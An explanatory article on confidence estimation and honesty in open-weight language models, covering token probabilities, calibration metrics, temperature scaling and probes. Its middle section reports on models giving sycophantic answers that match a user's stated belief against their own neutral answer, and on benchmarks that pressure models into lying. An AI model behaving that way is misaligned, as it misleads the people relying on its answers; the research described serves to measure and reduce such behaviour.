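# White-box methods for confidence and honesty in open-weight language models

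## Access to a model's internals, calibration and honesty

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which sets billions of internal numbers called weights. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. People ask these assistants about subjects such as medicines, contracts and taxes. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers have responded by attaching a confidence estimate to each answer, so that readers can judge how far to trust it, and by trying to keep a model from asserting what its internal computation represents as false.

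White-box methods read or change a model's internal numbers, so they need an open-weight model or the maker's cooperation. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware; Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families include many such models. Closed models, which include most of the strongest ones, stay on their makers' servers, and users reach them through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text and get text back.

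### One question through a model

Suppose a language model is asked, "Do antibiotics cure the common cold?" The right answer is no, because viruses cause colds, but many people believe otherwise. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation that leads from a question to an answer. Qwen publishes the dimensions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base (2026), an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, which provide concrete sizes for this computation.

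The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5-9B-Base has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, some of them padding. Each token has its own row in a table of embeddings, and each row is a vector of 4,096 numbers. From here on the model works only with vectors, one for each token.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "cure" can come to reflect that the subject is antibiotics. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately; some researchers liken it to a memory, in which certain patterns in the vector trigger the addition of stored content. Both parts add their result to the vector they received, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*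 (2026) writes compactly:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the vector of numbers that the model holds for one token at that depth. (Three in four of Qwen's layers use a cheaper relative of ordinary attention.)

After the last layer the model takes the hidden state at the final position, rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every vocabulary entry. That gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

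p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose only three tokens have logits large enough to matter: "No" at 6, "Yes" at 3.5 and "It" at 2. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them. One adjustment is to divide all the logits by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same three tokens get probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Top-k and nucleus sampling discard the unlikely tokens before the draw. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one, until the answer is complete.

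The word "No" looks the same whether the model assigned it a probability of 0.91 or 0.51. This number is the probability of the token at that position, and researchers have to test whether it is also a fair estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

### What each level of access exposes

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for estimating uncertainty by what they need from the model. Black-box methods need only the text. For example, a user can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. Grey-box methods also need the token probabilities. White-box methods need the hidden states, the attention weights or the parameters, so users have to host the model themselves.

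For the antibiotics question, a black-box user gets one word. A grey-box user can get probabilities for that word and the alternatives, up to 248,320 in total, though an API may return only the top few. Someone running Qwen3.5-9B-Base themselves has all of those probabilities, plus 32 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each for every token (about 131,000 numbers per token), and can change any of the hidden-state numbers before the computation continues.

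Confidence from token probabilities uses the output of the softmax. Semantic entropy uses several sampled answers: it groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Its best-known form weights the groups by token probabilities, and Kang and colleagues therefore class it as grey-box. A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, often from a single layer, to tell true statements or correct answers from false ones. Steering changes the hidden states instead of reading them. Usually it adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α, at some layer during generation:

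h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + αv

Every later layer then computes from the altered state, so the logits shift too, and with them the words.

Researchers use these labels differently. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, have only two levels and count any method that needs token probabilities as white-box. P(True) asks a model whether its answer is right and uses the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. Their table lists it as white-box, while the table of Kang and colleagues lists it as black-box, even though the definitions Kang and colleagues give would seem to make it grey-box. A separate grey-box level is still useful because a company can release token probabilities while keeping everything else private. Many companies release neither token probabilities nor hidden states. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation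 Methods for Large Language Models*, say black-box methods matter because mainstream APIs don't provide logits or hidden states.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a method, with any level of access to a model, gives each of the model's answers a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Scores can have one of these properties without the other.

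An invented example has 20 answers, 14 right and 6 wrong, and three ways of scoring confidence in them. The graded score uses three levels of confidence. The flat score gives every answer 0.70. The split score gives every right answer 1.00 and every wrong one 0.99, a pattern taken from *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

| Answers | Graded score | Flat score | Split score |
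|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 wrong | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 4 right | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 wrong | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 right | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 wrong | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

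ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

With ten equal-width bins, the graded score fills three. At 0.95, 7 of 8 answers are right, so accuracy is 0.875 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.075. The gap is 0.083 at 0.75 and 0.05 at 0.55. Weighting the three gaps by their 8, 6 and 6 answers out of 20 gives an error of 0.07. The flat score fills one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its error is zero. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this degenerate case, in which the confidences are perfectly calibrated but carry no information about which answers are right.

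Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE also depends on where the bins fall, and that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. If a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors can cancel out. Estimating ECE also takes many answers. In a bin of six answers, getting one more right or wrong changes the accuracy by 17 percentage points, so 20 answers are only enough to show how ECE works.

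The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A wrong answer at 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the total, and a right one adds only 0.0025. The graded score's total over the 20 answers is 3.81, or 0.19 on average. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster can expect the best result only by reporting the true probabilities. It also combines calibration with discrimination, and *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions the standard decomposition into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is subtracted from this and measures how well the score sorts answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The calibration term is added and measures how far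 the number given to each group is from the group's accuracy. Both terms are zero for the flat score, so it stays at 0.21. For the graded score, resolution is 0.025 and the calibration term is 0.005. For the split score, resolution is the full 0.21 because its groups are entirely right and entirely wrong, but the calibration term is 0.294 because it puts 0.99 on answers that are all wrong.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with half credit for a tie, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies:

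AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

The example has 14 × 6 = 84 such pairs. Under the graded score, each of the 7 right answers at 0.95 ranks above five wrong ones and ties with one, so together they earn 38.5 points. The 4 right answers at 0.75 add 16 points and the 3 at 0.55 add 4.5, for a total of 59 out of 84, or 0.70. Under the flat score, every pair is a tie, which gives 0.50, the same as guessing. The split score ranks the right answer higher in every pair, which gives 1.00.

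AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a term from signal detection. The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence scores at or above a threshold against the share of wrong answers at or above it, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

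ECE and the Brier score both rate the flat score above the split score, but the split score is better for a reader who wants to know which of the 20 answers to check. It is also easy to fix if some answers have already been marked right or wrong, because relabelling 0.99 as 0 makes it perfect on all three measures. No relabelling helps the flat score. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it does not show what a confidence of 0.8 means. That is a fair criticism of AUROC on its own, but discrimination seems harder to add afterwards than calibration.

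Real confidence scores can also rank answers fairly well while being badly calibrated. Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open-weight model, on questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. A confidence score derived from the model's average token probability had a respectable AUROC of 0.71 but a very poor ECE of 0.74. Deeper access to a model does not guarantee a better ranking either. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions to Llama 3 8B, Kang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than chance, for a white-box score computed from attention weights, and 0.76 for asking the model how confident it was. A white-box classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.85.

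### Accurate, calibrated, truthful, honest

An answer is accurate if it is right, and a set of confidences is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it represents internally as true. Accuracy and truthfulness are similar, but a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero for accuracy without making a false statement. A model can also be honest but poorly calibrated, for example if it faithfully reports an internal confidence of 0.9 in answers that are right only half the time.

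Researchers have often conflated honesty with accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what one believes and what is factually accurate, so every sincere mistake counts as a failure of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure knowledge. They ask a model a factual question neutrally several times and treat a consistent answer as its belief, though whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed. They then pressure the model to say something else, for example by having it write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models available in early 2025, accuracy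 tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are old now and the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

A model might answer "Yes" to the antibiotics question because it has absorbed a common error. It gives the same answer however one phrases the question, and nobody is pressing it to do so. The answer is inaccurate and untruthful, but honest. Making the model more honest would not help the person asking, because it has no better answer to give. One wrong answer also doesn't show that the model is poorly calibrated, because calibration is a property of many answers. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to claims of this sort and six in ten of them are right, it is calibrated even though it is wrong here. Models do absorb common errors in practice.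 Ren and colleagues recount that on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they repeated the misconceptions more often, and that still larger models later reversed the trend.

In the other version, the model answers "No" when someone asks neutrally and "Yes" when the user adds "I'm fairly sure they do." This is sycophancy, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives its most popular definition as a tendency toward responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a case only if the model demonstrably knows the right answer under a neutral prompt, since otherwise ignorance could be mistaken for deference. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader definition that requires no factual error. It includes unearned praise and failures to correct the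 user, but excludes ordinary warmth and real agreement. The relevant sense for factual advice is the narrow one, agreeing with the user against the answer the model would otherwise give.

The sycophantic "Yes" is as inaccurate and untruthful as the sincere one, and the two outputs are identical. The sycophantic answer also seems dishonest, and it would count as dishonest under the test of Ren and colleagues because it differs from the answer the model gives without pressure. But the user's remark is itself information, and the model may have revised its estimate because of it. In that case, the answer matched what the model then represented as true, and the model was gullible rather than dishonest.

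Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make a similar argument in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They gave four recent closed models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. Willingness to defer to users was also correlated with willingness to accept good corrections. Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and concerned questions the model had first got wrong. In open-weight models, deleting a small set of weights that supported sycophancy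 also weakened useful updating.

This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the full explanation is a model flattering the user while internally representing the correct answer. A habit of agreement acquired in training could persist whoever is reading, and the closed models' answers alone cannot show what they represented internally when they gave way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that researchers have no working definition of honesty for a model if they have no insight into what it assesses as true. An open-weight model's hidden states might supply that insight, if someone can show that a probe on them detects what the model assesses as true.

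### A confidence for each answer

Developers mostly publish average scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores in each but no measure of calibration in any. Average accuracy helps people choose a model, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to act on a particular answer. If two models are each right nine times in ten, the one that flags its doubtful tenth answer is more useful for that decision than one that sounds equally confident in all ten.

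If a reader has time to check only six of the 20 invented answers, the flat score gives no guidance on which to choose, and six checks will find 1.8 of the six errors on average. Checking the six answers that the graded score puts at 0.55 finds three errors, and the split score identifies all six. A system can use the same ordering for deferral, which means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, when confidence falls below a threshold. Deferring on everything below 0.95 in the graded score leaves 8 answers, 7 of them right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%, but the reader gets no answer to the other 12 questions. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A person might accept 0.8 for the name of a film but want far more for the dose of a drug. Choosing a threshold this way requires calibrated scores, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8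 are right.

Servajean and Servajean warn that two models can differ in discrimination because they differ in skill, since how well a model does the task limits how much information it has for judging its own answers. They recommend dividing meta-d′, a measure from psychology, by the model's sensitivity on the task itself to see how much of the available information the confidence ratings use. This ratio is suited to comparing how well models judge themselves. Someone taking a model's advice is more concerned with how many errors get through and how many good answers are lost to caution, and a comparison for that purpose should include the full benefit of a stronger model's extra skill.

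Someone who has the weights of a smaller open model can read its token probabilities and hidden states, and steer it as it answers. Can they use this access to make the model's confidence a better guide to whether each answer is correct than the confidence of a stronger model available only through an API? If so, does knowing better which answers to trust make up for the smaller model's extra wrong answers?

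## Confidence from token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a confidence score built from those probabilities takes almost no extra computation. The hard part is using single-token probabilities to estimate the chance that an answer is correct.

### When the answer is one letter

Multiple choice is the easiest case, because one token stands for the whole answer. Suppose a model reads "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth, followed by "Answer:". Its logits for the next token are 5 for "B", 4 for "A", 3.5 for "The", 2 for "C" and 1 for "D", and the other tokens' logits are too low to matter. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.60, 0.22, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.01.

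The 0.13 on "The" belongs to replies that open with a full sentence and could go on to name any of the cities. One way to handle it is to divide the probability of the chosen letter ℓ* by the total probability of the valid letters:

confidence(ℓ*) = P(ℓ*) / Σ_ℓ P(ℓ)

That raises the confidence in "B" from 0.60 to 0.70. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that this choice can determine whether a model looks calibrated. They audited 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, wording the prompt for each benchmark in five ways and asking 500 questions each time. Their main results come from five post-trained models. Switching between the raw and the normalised probability changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when they used one consistent rule for reading off the model's answer. In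 the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, the ECE was 0.891 with one definition and 0.066 with the other. Researchers publish both versions under the same name, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

### Scoring a whole sentence

Most answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Software adds logarithms instead, because products of many small numbers soon become too small to store:

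log P(answer) = Σ_t log p(token_t | question, earlier tokens)

Suppose the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with probabilities of 0.30 for "The", 0.95 for "capital", 0.99 each for "of", "Australia" and "is", and 0.70 for "Canberra". The product is 0.19. Each extra token can only lower the product, so this score penalises long answers whether or not they are right.

The length-normalised score divides the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens T. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form:

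perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ_t log p(token_t))

The perplexity of the Canberra sentence is 1.31. Its inverse, 0.76, is the geometric mean of the six token probabilities. Normalising by length keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens, but it also lets padding raise the score. If the model adds ten words of padding at 0.99 each, the product falls only from 0.19 to 0.18, while the geometric mean rises from 0.76 to 0.90, even though the padding has no bearing on whether Canberra is the capital.

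Both scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary at a position:

H_t = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the top token has probability 0.70. The entropy is 0.61 nats if one other token has the remaining 0.30, and 1.63 nats if thirty other tokens have 0.01 each. The top token's probability is the same in both cases, so only the entropy distinguishes uncertainty between two tokens from uncertainty spread over many.

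### Wording and fact

The least probable token in the Canberra sentence is "The", because the model could just as well have started with "Canberra" or "It's". Its low probability has nothing to do with geography. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note that a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and that it is unclear how to get a confidence in Paris from the token probabilities.

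This can mislead badly, as a hypothetical comparison shows. The second question is about the year of an obscure treaty, and the model always replies with just a number.

| Capital of Australia | Probability | Year of the treaty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | "1415" | 0.45 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.21 | "1416" | 0.35 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.19 | "1414" | 0.20 |
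| All answers naming another city | 0.30 | | |

The most probable answer has a probability of 0.30 for the first question and 0.45 for the second, so sequence probability ranks the treaty date as the safer answer. But the three phrasings of Canberra have a combined probability of 0.70, while 1415 has only 0.45. Semantic entropy relies on adding probabilities in this way. Length normalisation doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it averages uncertainty about how to begin the answer with uncertainty about which city to name.

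When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the wording of its answer is fixed in advance. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) considered it crucial that the model sees the options before choosing, because otherwise its probability would be split among variants of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

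Their method P(True) applies the same approach to open questions. The model first answers freely. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. This verdict is a single token however the answer was phrased, and the probability of "(A)" is the confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, maths problems and code, using pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 0.5 and calibration was poor. With 20 examples, calibration was good, though AUROC improved less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more for short answers than for long ones. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than the rest,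 and this gap grew with model size. Models found it harder to judge their own answers than options written by people, perhaps because the wrong answers a model generates are ones it finds plausible.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were clearly not calibrated on question answering. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger pretrained models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, and that calibration generally improved with size. But both accuracy and calibration dropped sharply when they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Comparing concrete options is apparently easier for the models than judging whether any of them is true.

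OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they no longer did after reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. The same probability can also correspond to quite different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 0.96, while answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right 55% of the time.

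Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for both halves of this history. Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a text. Take the set A of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model gives them a total probability of p̂(A), while their true share of the training distribution is p(A). The gap between the two is a simple measure of miscalibration:

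δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

If we multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would be an easy way to lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ. A small δ is a weaker property than a low ECE because it covers only one threshold.

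Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea from texts to meanings. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it assigns 70% probability to one meaning, it could reduce its loss by shifting some probability away from all phrasings of that meaning. To do so, it must represent how likely it is to give an answer that means Paris before it starts writing. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. In their tests, on four datasets and models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated over meanings. Post-trained models and pretrained models that reasoned before answering were not.

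A calibrated pretrained model still makes things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The rate is roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

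Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to those questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

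Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, and it also pushes token probabilities towards 0 or 1. Suppose the evidence in a model's training supports option A with a probability of 0.6 and option B with 0.4, and the model chooses A with probability q. If it earns 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when the model always chooses A (q = 1). Pretraining instead uses cross-entropy loss, whose expected value is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is lowest when q matches the evidence, at 0.6.

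Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two kinds of training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 labelled examples, using either cross-entropy on the answer token or reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. For the 8-billion model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, ECE was 0.168 before training, 0.060 after cross-entropy training and 0.148 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.3% with cross-entropy and to 83.8% with reinforcement learning. These results fit the explanation but aren't a clean test of it, because only the reinforcement-learning version reasoned before answering.

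Post-training affects some companies' models much more than others'. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured the probabilities of answer letters in up to 20 open-weight models, including pretrained, post-trained and reasoning versions. Many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on a single letter, whatever the question, but Mistral's were an exception. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated the probability on one letter, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models kept their probabilities spread out and were sometimes better calibrated than the pretrained versions. These companies all compete on much the same benchmarks, so benchmark grading alone can't explain the difference. Müller and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in details of training that the companies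 have not disclosed.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature, which controls how random sampling is, can also correct overconfidence. Researchers find the temperature T at which the model's probabilities best match its accuracy on questions with known answers, then divide the logits by T on all later questions. This does not change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

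Take an invented model that answers yes-or-no questions, and sort its answers by the gap between the two logits:

| Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Share right | Confidence at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 69% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 83% | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 92% | 0.92 |

The model is badly overconfident, but its answers are right more often when the gaps between logits are larger, and dividing the logits by a single number, the temperature, corrects the overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022. Their assistant models, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, looked badly miscalibrated, and a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

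If the gap is 12 on every question and 80% of the answers are right, a temperature of 8.7 turns every confidence into 0.80. ECE is then almost zero, but the score is flat again and can't help find the errors. With two options, temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers by confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. With more options, the order can change slightly because confidence also depends on how many other options there are and how strong they are, but there is no reason to expect this to help much.

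Müller and colleagues argue that many current models are in this second position, with logit gaps so large that the remaining differences are mostly noise. They did not test this across a range of temperatures. Their claim that such models have lost all ability to rank answers looks too strong as a general rule about post-trained models, given what other researchers have found on short factual questions. Still, their advice to check how the scores are distributed, and not only their ECE, before relying on token probabilities is sound.

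### Short factual answers

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, reduced the score to a single position. They let the model answer once, find the first token with content (skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:"), take the 100 most probable tokens there, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute the entropy H. First-token confidence is then

φ = 1 − H / log 100

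If the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "Canberra", 0.26 to "Sydney", 0.03 to "Melbourne" and 0.01 to "Perth", H is 0.75 and φ is 0.84. So φ would need to be calibrated on labelled answers before it could be used as the probability that an answer is right.

Gabriel and Wang tested post-trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. They also sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed in meaning with the original. Average AUROC was 0.820 for first-token confidence and 0.793 for agreement, and the first-token method needed only about an eleventh as much generation. Asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.700. The first-token method's advantage over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel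 and Wang claim only that it matches agreement. Combining the two signals raised AUROC by 0.021 on average, so the first token apparently contains much of the information that ten samples give about a short answer.

The result depends on answers starting with the fact in question. If a model opens with "The capital", it seems the method would measure the entropy at "The". The method also does not catch confident falsehoods, where the model assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong name.

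Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use every token instead. They first collect the token entropies from a set of reference answers, ideally ones known to be right. For a new answer, they find the share of reference entropies that lie at or below its mean entropy, and the share at or below its highest. The Calibrated Entropy Score is the geometric mean of the two shares:

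CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy))

An answer whose mean exceeds 60% of the reference values and whose peak exceeds 95% scores 0.75. Higher scores are more suspicious. The score includes the peak because one uncertain token can make an answer wrong even when the average looks fine.

Across ten models and eight question-answering datasets, the score did about as well as the best methods that need several samples, but it barely beat plain perplexity. For Llama 3 8B, Villani and colleagues report AUROCs that average 0.665 over the eight datasets, against 0.660 for perplexity and 0.637 for semantic entropy. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which returned token probabilities through its API, the figures are 0.678, 0.674 and 0.578. These results probably overstate the score's performance a little, because the reference values and the evaluation came from the same 500 answers per test. The method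 is also weak on answers shorter than ten tokens, where first-token confidence does well.

Those figures measure only discrimination. The audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee is more useful on calibration, and its results are uneven. The table gives their figures for MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The last column is for the confidence the model stated when asked, as a number between 0 and 1.

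| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |

Token probabilities beat stated confidence by a wide margin for every model. They are also available for every answer, whereas Mistral-7B, with one wording of the prompt, stated a usable confidence less than 5% of the time on three of the five benchmarks. But an error of 0.3 or 0.5 is still far too large to treat the probabilities as the chance that an answer is correct, and on the four easier benchmarks their advantage mostly disappeared or reversed. Someone with the weights of a small model can't assume that its token probabilities are calibrated and has to measure their calibration with the prompt they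 intend to use.

### Long answers

Advice usually takes more than one word, and scores for whole answers get worse as the answers get longer. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from 12 post-trained and reasoning models. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.06 for 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion for 2,403.

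Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods tested, tries to remove uncertainty about wording from the confidence at each token. It uses a separate language model to sort the most probable alternatives to a token into those that preserve the meaning and those that contradict it, then multiplies the resulting confidences. In the long responses, the product shrank toward zero just as a raw sequence probability would, and a single mistake by the sorting model could ruin the score for the entire response.

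Averaging token probabilities keeps the score for a long answer away from zero but hides errors in individual tokens. Suppose an answer has 199 tokens with probability 0.98 and one token, a drug dose, with probability 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.974, compared with 0.980 if the dose were also at 0.98. A reader could not tell from these scores that the dose, the only part that matters, is close to a guess in the first answer. The token with the highest entropy might be the dose, or it might be a place where the model could equally have written "however" or "but". Villani and colleagues tested their score only on short answers.

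P(True) did not cope better in these tests, though it should have, since its verdict is one token however long the answer is. Many models gave nearly every response a score close to 1, and the scores had no meaningful relation to whether the response was right. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the same collapse they found in the answer letters, which would explain why the method worked on the pretrained models of 2022 but fails on these post-trained models from 2024 and 2025. Stated confidence also failed, though it was slightly better in some reasoning models. The only well-calibrated measure of the four was how often ten separately sampled responses reached the same final answer.

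### After a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Yaldiz and colleagues found that when the answer that follows is a single letter, its probability is almost useless as a measure of confidence. They sampled 64 responses per question from the three Qwen3 models, before any further training. The final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, whether the answer was right or wrong.

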